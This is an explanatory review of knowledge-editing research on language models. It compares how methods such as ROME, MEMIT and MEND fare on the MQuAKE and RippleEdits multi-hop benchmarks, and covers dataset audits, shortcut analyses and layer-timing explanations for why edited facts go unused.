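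| GPT-J, real changes | Edit-wise | Instance-wise | Multi-hop | Multi-hop with chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100.0% | 34.3% | 46.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 19.5% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| MEND | 99.0% | 98.5% | 16.0% | 38.2% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 97.7% | 0.3% | 11.3% |
| MEMIT | 100.0% | 98.9% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

ROME and MEMIT made every edit successfully, but the edited models answered almost none of the questions that depended on those edits. This is the paper's clearest case of models recalling a new fact without using it. Chain-of-thought prompting raised ROME's accuracy on these questions to only 11.3%.

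MEND, by contrast, kept 38.2 of the original 46.8 points when the model wrote out its steps, and nearly half of the original score without those steps. Zhong and colleagues suggest that MEND may be particularly good at editing certain relations, such as head of state, but they didn't test this. The dataset is also narrow, so a method that works well for a few political offices could score well on much of it.

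ROME nearly matched the unedited model on false two-hop facts, where MEND scored 11.3%, while MEND came close on real changes, where ROME scored 11.3%. A method's average on one set is therefore a poor guide to how well it will handle a different kind of fact.

The comparison with the unedited model is also a little uneven. To measure how well GPT-J could answer these questions before editing, Zhong and colleagues accepted outdated answers as well as current ones, using a list that GPT-3.5 produced. For a question about the British Prime Minister's spouse, for example, the spouses of several past prime ministers might count as correct. This raises the score before editing and makes the later drop look larger, but ROME's 0.3% would be poor against any baseline. The researchers left Vicuna out of this test because its training was recent enough that it might already have included the new facts.

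### Many edits at once

All the results so far come from models that received the edits for one case only. In practice a developer would want to correct many facts in the same model, so Zhong and colleagues also grouped the cases and applied all the edits of a group together. The largest counterfactual group held all 3,000 cases, which between them contain about 6,100 edits. The table gives multi-hop accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting:

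| Cases edited together | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, false facts | 11.8% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 5.4% |
| MEND, false facts | 11.7% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 6.1% |

| Cases edited together | 1 | 100 | 500 | 1,868 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, real changes | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MEND, real changes | 38.2% | 17.4% | 12.7% | 4.6% |

MEND did well on real changes, but its score more than halved when 100 cases were edited together and fell close to zero with all 1,868. MEMIT had stored 10,000 edits well in its designers' tests. On MQuAKE, the edited model's accuracy on questions that depend on the edits roughly halved as more edits were added, even though there were fewer than 10,000. MEMIT's success at storing many facts therefore didn't carry over to using them.

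### Are the new facts "hard coded"?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that current methods add new facts by "hard coding them into the model by updating weights locally" rather than integrating them as knowledge. On this view, an edit is like an exception written into a piece of software. The model learns to complete a particular kind of sentence with a particular word, and the rest of it works as before.

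The data support the first half of that claim well. In more than 90% of the cases where GPT-J could give a new fact and every other fact in its chain, it still missed the question that depended on them. Two models failed this way with false facts, and GPT-J did so again with real ones. The generous scoring makes this evidence more convincing, because the models failed despite it.

The experiments did not test the second half of the claim, that local changes to the weights are the reason. Zhong and colleagues recorded the models' answers but didn't look inside the networks. They also couldn't compare a local edit with a broader change that stored the fact equally well, because fine-tuning, the only method they tried that used ordinary training, mostly failed to store it. Unedited GPT-J also missed more than half the questions about facts it had learned in training, so a model can fail to combine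 facts even when they weren't hard coded.

ROME's two-hop result also counts against the strongest version of the claim. If an edit only made the model repeat one sentence, the model couldn't have written the new fact as an intermediate step and continued correctly from it. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhong and colleagues say more carefully that recalling facts explicitly helps edited models a great deal, but that the models "struggle to utilize the edited knowledge internally". This description fits most of their results better than "hard coding" does, although ROME's results on three and four hops show that writing out the steps is often not enough.

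### RippleEdits: a wider test of consequences

Multi-hop questions test only one way a new fact can affect others. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested several more in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, at about the same time as MQuAKE. Their test, RippleEdits, checks the other facts that have to change after an edit, which they call its ripple effects. For example, moving Rome from Italy to France would have a large ripple effect, since it would also change the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in the city.

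Their running example is an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, a man named Nicholas Carminowe. RippleEdits then checks six things:

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow by a logical rule change too | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
| Compositionality I | The model can go on from the new object to another fact | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
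| Compositionality II | The model can reach the edited fact from another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The edit holds under the subject's other names | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Other correct objects of the same relation remain | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Unaffected facts about the subject stay the same | Prince's mother is the same |

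Compositionality I corresponds to MQuAKE's two-hop questions with the edit in the first hop, and Compositionality II to those with the edit in the second. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) sorted a subset of MQuAKE's two-hop cases by the edit's position and used 240 with the edit in the first hop and 359 with it in the second.

Cohen and colleagues drew their edits from Wikidata in three groups. "Recent" has 2,000 true facts that editors had added or changed from July 2022 on. "Random" has 1,000 false edits about subjects of varying popularity. "Popular" has 1,000 false edits about subjects from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages. The paper's abstract lists 5,000 edits, but the groups add up to 4,000. Each edit comes with around 19 to 27 test questions on average. The researchers checked 200 of the questions by hand and found that all made sense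 and 98.5% were grammatical.

Before scoring, they removed every edit that hadn't taken hold and every question that the model had answered wrongly before the edit. For GPT-J this left about 700 to 800 edits in each group, with roughly a third of the questions in the Recent and Random groups and three quarters in the Popular group. The scores therefore show what happens once an edit has worked and when the model knew enough to answer in the first place. For GPT-J they were as follows, with ROME's score before MEMIT's:

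| GPT-J, ROME / MEMIT | Recent | Random | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 15.2% / 18.0% | 53.8% / 53.0% | 5.5% / 7.0% |
| Compositionality I | 29.5% / 35.0% | 40.8% / 35.7% | 44.1% / 45.9% |
| Compositionality II | 50.5% / 48.1% | 49.9% / 48.2% | 21.0% / 23.7% |
| Subject aliasing | 90.3% / 88.4% | 93.8% / 95.6% | 98.6% / 100% |
| Preservation | 99.4% / 98.6% | 15.2% / 18.2% | 99.0% / 100% |
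| Relation specificity | 60.0% / 42.2% | 39.4% / 39.9% | 22.3% / 24.8% |

The edited model usually gave the new fact when a question used another name for the subject, but it got at least half the questions wrong in almost every category about an edit's consequences. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the changes happen mostly "at a surface-level without propagating to other related facts", which is close to Zhong and colleagues' conclusion.

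The failure looks worse on MQuAKE than on RippleEdits. A model edited with MEMIT answered 24–48% of the two-hop questions in RippleEdits, but at most about 8% of the MQuAKE cases whose facts it could recall. Some of the gap arises because RippleEdits keeps only questions that the model could answer before the edit, whereas GPT-J could answer only 40.5% of MQuAKE's. If all of MEMIT's successes on MQuAKE fell within that 40.5%, its score on them would be about 17%, which is closer to the RippleEdits range but still below it.

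MQuAKE also has longer chains and up to four edits per case, while RippleEdits stops at two hops and a single edit. RippleEdits also has a generous scoring rule, which counts an answer as correct if the right name appears anywhere in the next 20 tokens. On both tests, edited models often fail to use a new fact, but a figure such as 7% depends heavily on the questions in the test.

Later papers disagree about which consequences of an edit are hardest for models. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) says that models do worst on two-hop questions, while *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalisation the hardest. On GPT-J, neither claim holds for all three groups of facts, because logical generalisation scores were far below two-hop scores for Recent and Popular facts but above them for Random ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that models have more trouble applying the consequences of edits to popular subjects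 because so many other facts are tied to those subjects.

RippleEdits also showed damage that MQuAKE doesn't measure. Its relation specificity questions ask about facts that the edit shouldn't touch, such as Prince's mother after an edit to his siblings. GPT-J answered all of these correctly before the edit, but after a ROME edit it got only 60.0% right in the Recent group and 22.3% in the Popular group. ROME did better on CounterFact, where the locality questions concern other subjects. Facts about the edited subject are probably more likely to be damaged because they share the subject's key.

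The preservation score of about 15–18% in the Random group deserves less weight because the group has only 0.4 preservation questions per edit on average, and the filter then removed about two thirds of all the group's questions.

### What the models answered instead

Cohen and colleagues also looked at 200 wrong answers from each of three models edited with ROME. The models gave the old answer in 27% of these failures for GPT-2 XL, 24% for GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) and 20.5% for LLaMA. In the rest, they declined to answer, with words such as "unknown" or "a mystery", or gave a wrong name or unrelated text. If the edit had changed only how the models completed one sentence, they should usually have given the old answer.

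So the edits did change how the models answered related questions, but not in the right way. This complicates the comparison with hard coding, because an exception in a program normally leaves everything else alone. RippleEdits suggests that an edit affects much of what the model knows about the subject but doesn't update it consistently.

Larger models did somewhat better. Averaged over all criteria and groups, ROME scored 50.6% on GPT-2 XL, 51.6% on GPT-J and 63.1% on GPT-NeoX.

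Cohen and colleagues found that a much simpler method, which they call in-context editing, did better than ROME. It leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact before the question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On LLaMA it averaged 82.2%, compared with 53.0% for ROME, and on GPT-NeoX it averaged 75.0%, compared with 63.1%. On Compositionality I questions, LLaMA got 74–85% right with the new fact in the prompt, and 36–48% right when ROME had written it into the weights.

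The comparison is inexact because each score covers only the edits that worked for that method, but the difference is large enough to show that LLaMA could often combine a new fact in its prompt with what it already knew. Weak reasoning therefore can't be the only cause of its trouble with ROME's edits. In one clear exception, GPT-NeoX scored 29.0% with the fact in the prompt and 54.3% with ROME on Compositionality I questions about recent facts.

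The pattern also appears in models newer than GPT-J. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, reran RippleEdits on 100 Popular edits, using MEMIT on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. LLaMA-3 scored 45% on Compositionality I and 19% on logical generalisation, and Qwen2.5 scored 39% and 6%, in the same range as GPT-J's 45.9% and 7.0%. Only 44 of the 100 edits succeeded on LLaMA-3, so its scores are based on few cases and on a different selection of facts from Qwen's.

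## Do the flaws found in MQuAKE undo its result?

The flaws don't undo MQuAKE's main result, that edited models recall new facts but rarely answer questions that depend on them, but they distort its results when many facts are edited at once. Separately, the size of the failure is uncertain because the unedited model may have answered some multi-hop questions without linking any facts.

### What the audits found

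The correct answer to each MQuAKE case assumes that only that case's edits have been made. When researchers apply the edits of many cases together, an edit from one case can change a fact that another case relies on.

In *DeepEdit*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted how often this happens in the 3,000-case counterfactual subset, which had become the usual test for new methods. With every edit in place, the listed answer was wrong in 998 cases.

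In *MQuAKE-Remastered*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) then audited the whole test, arrived at the same 998 and sorted the errors into five types. The first author, Shaochen (Henry) Zhong of Rice University, is not Zexuan Zhong.

| Error | Counterfactual subset (3,000 cases) | Real changes (1,868 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Edits from 100 cases change a fact in a case that should stay unedited | 2,013 (67%) | 1,421 (76%) |
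| With all cases edited, one case's edits change a fact in another | 998 (33%) | 1 |
| Two edits give the same fact different objects | 3 | none reported |
| All three questions leave out a hop | 672 (22%) | 233 (12%) |
| Duplicate cases | 4 | 4 |

Two cases about Helsinki show how one case's edit can make another case's listed answer wrong. The first asks who created the official language of the city where the Finnish politician Matti Vanhanen worked. Its edit changes Helsinki's official language from Finnish to Black Speech, an invented language from Tolkien's novels, so the answer becomes J. R. R. Tolkien. The second asks the same question about the city where the games company Housemarque has its headquarters. Its edit makes William Shakespeare the creator of Finnish, so the listed answer is Shakespeare. When both edits are applied, a model that reasons perfectly goes from Housemarque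 to Helsinki to Black Speech and answers "Tolkien", which the test marks as wrong.

This error becomes more common as the number of edits grows. Shaochen Zhong and colleagues found it in 14 cases when they edited 100 together, in 265 of 1,000, and in 619 of 2,000.

Edits can also affect cases that were meant to stay unedited. One case changes the Indian actor Kamal Haasan's citizenship to the United States. An unedited case asks for the continent of his country of citizenship, and its listed answer is still "Asia", although a model that has learned the edit should answer "North America".

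Outright contradictions are rare. The subset contains only one, in which one case changes the maker of the Ford Mustang to Nintendo and two others change it to Fiat.

### The question about Albert Mohler

The missing hops come from the way ChatGPT turned chains of facts into questions. One chain goes from the American theologian Albert Mohler to his employer to the employer's religion. A correct question would be "What religion is Albert Mohler's employer associated with?" ChatGPT wrote three versions, and all of them left out the employer. The first was "What religion is Albert Mohler associated with?"

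The case includes an edit that gives Mohler a new employer, so the listed answer changes to that employer's religion. But the question asks about Mohler's own religion, which the edit didn't change. A model that has learned the edit and answers the question as written will be marked wrong.

Shaochen Zhong and colleagues counted a case only if all three of its questions left out the same information. They found these cases automatically, by checking each question against a list of synonyms for every relation in the chain. They acknowledge that such lists can't be complete, so the count may include some questions that leave nothing out but are worded unusually.

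### What the correction changed

The auditors took their findings to MQuAKE's first authors, Zexuan Zhong and Zhengxuan Wu, who confirmed them and released a corrected subset, which the September 2024 version of the paper uses. Zhong and colleagues chose the cases in this subset so that, with every edit in place, each pair of subject and relation has only one object. This removes the Helsinki type of error and the contradictory edits.

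The table compares multi-hop accuracy on the counterfactual cases in the first and corrected versions, with GPT-J edited for one case at a time:

| Method | First | Corrected | First, with chain-of-thought | Corrected, with chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.4% | 40.5% | 42.1% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 9.2% | 8.0% | 11.5% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 7.6% | 7.4% | 18.1% | 19.9% |
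| MEMIT | 8.1% | 7.0% | 12.3% | 11.8% |

The largest change from the first version to the corrected one is 2.9 percentage points, in the unedited model's score. MEMIT's edits reduce that score by 81% in the first version and by 83% in the corrected one.

Some of these small changes come from a different mix of questions. The first subset had 1,000 cases of each chain length, whereas the corrected one has more short chains and only 729 with four hops. If each length were weighted equally in the corrected chain-of-thought results, ROME would score 18.3%, close to its original 18.1%, and the unedited model would score 41.0%.

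The correction matters more when all 3,000 cases share one edited model. MEMIT's score rose from 1.8% in the first version to 5.4% in the corrected one, so the first version overstated how badly MEMIT coped with many edits. Wrong answers in the test probably don't account for the whole difference. If they affected a third of the cases, and those cases were otherwise like the rest, the score would have dropped from 5.4% to about 3.6%. The redrawn sample may explain some of the remainder.

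The corrected subset still has 17 duplicates and 633 cases with a missing hop. Edits from 100 of its cases still change facts in 1,643 others. The correction also doesn't cover the full counterfactual set of 9,218 cases or the set of real changes.

### Which errors affect the main result?

The main result comes from editing one case at a time, so no other case can interfere. Of the five errors, only the missing hops can noticeably distort this result, since the duplicates are too few to matter.

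The 67% and 76% figures don't apply to the original experiments. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues asked each edited model only about the cases they had edited, so there were no unedited cases for an edit to affect. Shaochen Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this, but they omit the qualification from their abstract, which gives the 76% figure. They had good reason to want to test unedited cases too, because most facts in real use are unedited, and a method could do well on edited facts while damaging the others. The original MQuAKE experiments didn't check whether an edited model still answers unrelated multi-hop questions.

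**Missing hops make editing look worse.** A theologian and the institution that employs him probably have the same religion, so the unedited model can get the Mohler question right by answering it as written. After the edit, his employer's religion differs from his own, and answering the question as written gives the wrong answer. The error mostly spares the score before editing but lowers the score afterwards, which exaggerates the drop. A missing hop could also help an edited model by shortening the chain, but only if the shorter question happens to have the listed answer.

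The possible effect is limited, because the 633 cases are 21% of the corrected subset. If the edited models had failed all 633, removing those cases would raise MEMIT's score from 7.0% to 8.9%, ROME's from 7.4% to 9.4% and MEND's from 8.0% to 10.1%. If the unedited model had also answered all 633 correctly, which is very unlikely, its score without them would be 24.6%, still more than twice any edited model's.

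Under the same extreme assumptions, ROME's drop with chain-of-thought prompting would disappear, since the edited model would score 25.2% and the unedited one 23.3%. But if the unedited model did about as well on the flawed cases as on the others, its score would stay near 39.5%, well above ROME's.

Repairing the questions seems to have had little effect in practice. Shaochen Zhong and colleagues tested this with their own method, which keeps edits outside the weights, on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with all 3,000 cases edited. Rewriting only the questions raised accuracy from 39.6% to 45.1%. Removing only the clashes between cases raised it to 71.4%, and doing both raised it to 71.5%.

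The cases based on real changes are the cleanest evidence. Editing GPT-J with ROME or MEMIT cut its multi-hop accuracy on them from 34.3% to 0.3%. Only 233 of these 1,868 cases have a missing hop. Even if the unedited model had answered all 233 correctly, removing them would only lower its accuracy to 24.9%, and the edited models would stay at about 0.3%.

### Do the failures persist on repaired data?

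To see how much the clashes mattered, Wang and colleagues removed the 998 affected cases and reran the editing methods on Meta's LLaMA-2-7B. With all edits applied together, MEMIT scored 4.2% on the original subset and 4.8% on the remaining 2,002 cases. MEND scored 3.9% and 4.1%. Some of that small gain probably comes from the cleaned set's shorter chains, which average 2.7 hops, compared with 3.0 in the original.

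Wrong labels lower a method's score only on questions that it would otherwise have got right. MEMIT and MEND got few questions right, so wrong labels could lower their scores only slightly. Wang and colleagues' method, which doesn't change the weights, rose from 38.0% to 53.7% with GPT-3.5 on the same cleaned cases. The flaws therefore made stronger methods look much worse than they were, and researchers who compared methods on the original subset could have underestimated the gap between them.

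Wang and colleagues also assembled 429 harder cases that have four hops and four edits and don't clash with one another. MEMIT scored 0.9% on these with 100 cases edited together and 0.5% with all of them, so clashes between cases can't explain those scores.

Shaochen Zhong and colleagues selected 6,334 counterfactual cases whose edits don't affect each other, and rewrote the questions using a larger model. They tested ROME and MEND on Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. MEND answered 12–13% of all the questions correctly with 100 cases edited, and about 7% with every case edited. ROME scored below 1% throughout.

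We can learn little about reasoning from ROME's result. With 100 cases edited, nearly all the questions concern unedited cases, so a score below 1% means that the model had lost nearly all ability to answer questions. Meng and colleagues had already found that ROME deteriorates after a few dozen edits. The auditors don't report how the unedited models did on these questions, so the experiment can't measure a drop for MEND either. But bad questions probably don't explain MEND's low scores, because the auditors' own method answered more than half of the questions correctly with each of the three models.

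### Did the unedited model take shortcuts?

A more serious objection is that part of GPT-J's 40.5% score before editing may come from a shortcut. To answer "What is the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO?", a model is supposed to identify the CEO and then the CEO's country. But it may have seen "Twitter" and "United States" together so often that it gives the right answer without identifying the CEO. If an edit replaces the CEO with a Canadian, this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

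If much of the 40.5% came from shortcuts, the score overstates how well the unedited model combined facts. Some of the drop after editing would then reflect the loss of those shortcuts rather than a failure to use the new fact.

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, looked for such shortcuts in the original 3,000 cases. They counted how often the first subject and the final answer of each chain appear in the same paragraph of Wikipedia. The two appeared together at least once in more than two thirds of the cases, and in some cases more than 10,000 times:

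| First subject | Final answer | Times together in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island | English | 42,754 |
| Twitter | United States of America | 35,435 |
| Fanta | Atlanta | 25,834 |
| Jerry Rivers | Donald Trump | 0 |

A subject and an answer appearing together once is weak evidence that a model memorised a link between them, and answers such as "English" appear with many subjects. Ju and colleagues therefore also looked inside GPT-J. They identified the feed-forward neurons that contributed most to a correct answer, and measured how many of the neurons used for the single facts were also used for the multi-hop question.

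The overlap was 3.4% when the subject and answer appeared together at most 10 times and 2.9% when they appeared together more than 10 times. With chain-of-thought prompting, the figures were 3.6% and 3.5%. We would expect this pattern if the model skipped steps more often for familiar pairs, but the differences are small and the overlap is low in every case.

Ju and colleagues sorted the edited models' failures by cause. For GPT-J, they attributed a failure to shortcuts in 14.6% of cases with ROME, 19.2% with MEMIT and 19.0% with MEND. When they switched off the neurons they associated with shortcuts, such failures became less common and overall success improved.

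These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the drop shortcuts could explain. In Ju and colleagues' runs, GPT-J edited with ROME or MEMIT answered about 9% of the cases correctly, about 34 points below the unedited model's 43.4% in the first version of MQuAKE. If the edited models would have got every shortcut failure right without the shortcut, shortcuts would explain about 42% of the drop for ROME and 56% for MEMIT. If they would have got only 43.4% of those failures right, matching the unedited model's rate on all cases, the shares fall to 18% and 24%.

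The estimate is less favourable to Zexuan Zhong and colleagues' result for MEND. MEND scored 23.0% in these runs, a drop of only about 20 points, so the same calculation gives a share of 40% and an upper limit of 93%. It scored only 9.2% in the first version of MQuAKE, so the two experiments evidently differed. Ju and colleagues also attributed failure to a single fact in about a third of MEMIT's cases, whereas Zexuan Zhong and colleagues found that the model edited with MEMIT recalled every fact in more than 90% of cases.

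The true share could also be larger than these estimates. A ROME edit changes what the layer outputs for a subject whatever the question is about, so it may wipe out the link between Twitter and the United States along with the old CEO. The model would then fail a question it had answered through a shortcut, but it wouldn't give the old answer, so a researcher looking for surviving shortcuts could miss the case.

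Two results limit the objection. The first comes from the real changes, where MEND's edited model answered 16.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly without writing out its steps, while ROME's and MEMIT's each answered 0.3%. A shortcut learned before the edit leads to the old answer, so it can't have produced MEND's correct answers, although lucky guesses might have produced some. At least some questions were therefore answerable after the edit, and shortcuts in the unedited model can't explain why ROME and MEMIT failed nearly all of those. If none of MEND's correct answers were guesses, these failures account for nearly half of ROME's and MEMIT's 34-point drop.

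The other limit comes from tests on unedited models. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) introduced SOCRATES, a set of two-hop questions that excludes cases where the subject and answer appear together in training text. When answering directly, models combined the two facts well for some types of question but poorly overall. They did much better when they wrote out their steps.

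So 40.5% is probably too high an estimate of how well GPT-J could combine facts without writing out its steps, and Zexuan Zhong and colleagues' comparison without chain-of-thought prompting probably exaggerates the harm from editing. Shortcuts are a less convincing explanation when a model does write out its steps, and in that comparison GPT-J edited with MEMIT still scored only 11.8%, compared with 39.5% for the unedited model. But GPT-J is a small, old model, and it may have guessed from familiar pairs even while writing out steps, especially in the long chains that end in a continent or a language.

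### How much does the three-wording rule help?

MQuAKE counts a case as correct if the model answers any one of its three questions. Ju and colleagues recorded how many of the three each edited model got right, which makes it possible to work out the average accuracy per question:

| Model and method | Any wording right | All three right | Average per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 23.0% | 14.2% | 18.6% |
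| GPT-J, ROME | 8.9% | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 9.0% | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| LLaMA-2, MEND | 20.0% | 7.8% | 13.4% |
| LLaMA-2, ROME | 12.2% | 3.8% | 7.6% |
| LLaMA-2, MEMIT | 12.6% | 3.8% | 7.9% |

The rule added 2 to 7 points to the edited models' scores. LLaMA-2 gained more than GPT-J with every method because its answers depended more on the wording. The rule also protects the test from some of ChatGPT's bad questions, since a case with one or two faulty wordings still has a usable one.

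Counting a case as correct when any of its three wordings is answered correctly also raises the unedited model's score, and neither team reports how many wordings that model got right. In the worst case, it answered only one of the three in every successful case, and its accuracy would be 13.5% per question rather than 40.5%. ROME's 7.4% would be about 5.6% per question if its successes were spread across the wordings as they were in Ju and colleagues' runs. The edited model would still have lost more than half of the original accuracy.

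## Why can a model recall an edited fact but fail to reason with it?

Researchers have two main explanations, and which one fits better depends largely on where the edited fact falls in the chain. When the edited fact is the second hop, the model seems to work out that fact's subject too late, after the layers that hold the edit have run, so it gives the old answer. When the edited fact is the first hop, the edit takes effect too strongly, and the model tends to give the new object instead of going on to the next fact.

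### How a model answers a two-hop question in one pass

A transformer passes the text through its layers once to predict the next word. If it answers a two-hop question without writing out the intermediate step, both look-ups have to happen in that single pass. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", some layer has to produce John Lennon, the bridge entity, and a later layer has to produce Yoko Ono. Researchers call this latent multi-hop reasoning because the intermediate step never appears in the text.

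A model might also skip the bridge entity and recall a direct link between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, as with the factual shortcuts found in MQuAKE. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* that if models recall such combined facts directly, editing one of the underlying facts cannot change them.

They tested whether models take both steps, using Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Each of their 45,595 prompts combines two facts from Wikidata, and together the prompts cover 52 types of combination. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

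For the first hop, they took the model's internal vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and measured how strongly it favoured the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They then replaced the song with "Thriller" and measured again. If the description had no effect, the correct one would give the higher score only half the time. Across all the prompts, it did so 71% of the time in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, each at its best layer.

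For the second hop, they nudged the vector to favour Stevie Wonder more and checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to the one it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did for 64% of the prompts with the smallest model and 61% with the largest, again compared with 50% by chance. So larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second. Both tests succeeded for up to 46% of the prompts with the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance.

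That 46% is weaker evidence of a connected chain than it looks, because two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed about 45% of the time. The tests also count any change in the right direction as a success, however small, and don't check whether the model answers correctly. But Yang and colleagues examined one layer at a time, so they may have missed steps spread over several.

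Results also varied widely by type of question. In the largest model, both tests succeeded for more than 64% of the prompts in 12 of the 52 types. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* found similar variation in stronger models. The best of them combined the facts more than 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so less than 10% of the time overall.

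### Hopping too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers where each step happens. They wrote 82,020 two-hop prompts and removed those that a model could complete from only part of the question, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". They compared the prompts a model completed correctly with those it got wrong despite recalling each fact separately.

Their main tool, Patchscopes, copies an internal vector into a second prompt designed to make the model describe something. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the vector must have held information about him. Biran and colleagues used this method to look for the bridge entity at the last word of phrases like "the performer of Imagine". They found it in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first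 appeared around layer 8 on average when the model answered correctly. The final answer appeared at the end of the prompt around layer 17. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same order in a model where the bridge entity emerges by layer 5 and the second hop begins after that.

The two hops therefore rely on different layers, and a fact that the early layers can look up may be missing from the later ones. If the model identifies Lennon too late, the layers that could have supplied his wife's name have already run. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared around layer 9 when the model succeeded and around layer 12 when it failed. Four of the six models showed this delay, but in the other two the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

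Biran and colleagues tested the idea with back-patching. They took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer and let the model continue from there, which gave the information another chance to pass through the early layers. This produced the right answer for 32–66% of the failed prompts. But they counted a prompt as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has about 500 pairs. Nobody would know in advance which pair to use, so the figures are an upper limit on what better timing could fix.

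This order of steps may hold only for short chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on MQuAKE questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. On two-hop questions, they too found the bridge entity before the answer. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, however, the final answer first appeared around layer 4 on average, before the first bridge entity at around layer 6, an order that a strict step-by-step process can't produce.

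They suggest that the wording of the question prompts the model to recall many possibly relevant facts at once, and that later layers pick out the answer. A simpler possibility is that the model guesses the common endings of MQuAKE's long chains from the last words of the question. Either way, the timing explanation is best supported for two-hop questions.

### Why an edit may go unread

ROME and MEMIT write a new fact into early or middle layers (for MEMIT, the fourth to ninth of GPT-J's 28) and tie it to the subject's key. The edit has its full effect only when a vector very similar to that key reaches those layers.

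Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, give the example of an edit that changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. Two questions use this edit in different ways:

- **First hop:** "Who is the mayor of the capital city of Spain?" The question names Spain, so the early layers produce its key and the edit supplies Hartford. Later layers then only have to find Hartford's mayor, a fact that nobody edited.
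- **Second hop:** "What is the capital city of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship?" The question never names Spain, so the model has to infer it from Picasso. By the time Spain emerges, the layers that hold the edit have run, and the later layers still produce Madrid.

In the second question, there are two separate obstacles to the edit. Spain emerges too late, and it emerges at the end of the question, where the vector representing it may be quite different from the key computed at the word "Spain".

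Zhang, Li and colleagues found that at the end of a two-hop question, GPT-J's signal for the bridge entity peaked in layers 15–17 and its signal for the answer peaked in layers 21–24. Suppressing the bridge entity in layers 17–19 made the right answer less likely, while suppressing an unrelated word had no clear effect. All these layers come after the ones that MEMIT edits.

They then split some of MQuAKE's two-hop questions by the position of the edit. They edited GPT-J with PMET, a method that also writes facts into the early layers:

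| GPT-J, two-hop questions | Edit in the first hop | Edit in the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 50.6% | 41.7% |
| PMET | 64.3% | 2.9% |

The edited model scored higher than the unedited one on first-hop edits, perhaps because the facts that follow from the new objects are easier. It almost always failed on second-hop edits.

The same pattern appears, less sharply, in the original 3,000-case subset of MQuAKE, which includes 786 cases where the edit comes late in the chain. The edits had little effect on the answers in these cases. GPT-J gave the old answer in 44.3% of them before editing and 41.9% after editing with PMET. It gave the new answer in 7.0% before editing and 6.5% after.

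An unedited model can sometimes guess a "new" answer because many of the new answers are common ones, such as "English". Across all 3,000 cases, the unedited GPT-J gave the new answer 7.7% of the time without writing out its steps. In the first version of MQuAKE, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues reported 7.6% for ROME and 8.1% for MEMIT. The edited models may therefore have been no better at these questions than the unedited one, which would strengthen the original finding. The comparison is rough because the figures come from two separate sets of runs, in which the unedited model's score on the old answers also differed (39.6% and 43.4%).

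### Does it help to edit deeper layers?

If the edit comes too early in the network, also writing the fact into later layers should help. Zhang, Li and colleagues propose a method, IFMET, that edits the model twice. It first writes the fact into the early layers with a plain sentence such as "The capital city of Spain is". It then writes the fact into deeper layers with a sentence that doesn't name Spain, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is".

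They also tried versions that changed only the depth or only the sentence, on a subset of MQuAKE:

| Edits to GPT-J | Multi-hop accuracy | Direct recall of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers only (PMET) | 15.9% | 88.2% |
| Plus the plain sentence in deeper layers | 17.7% | 100.0% |
| Plus the two-hop sentence in early layers | 15.1% | 99.6% |
| Plus the two-hop sentence in deeper layers (IFMET) | 28.4% | 99.6% |

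Neither change helped much alone, but together they nearly doubled the score. The edit apparently has to be in the right layers and also respond to the vector the model produces there when the prompt implies Spain without naming it. This supports the timing explanation but shows that timing is only part of the problem.

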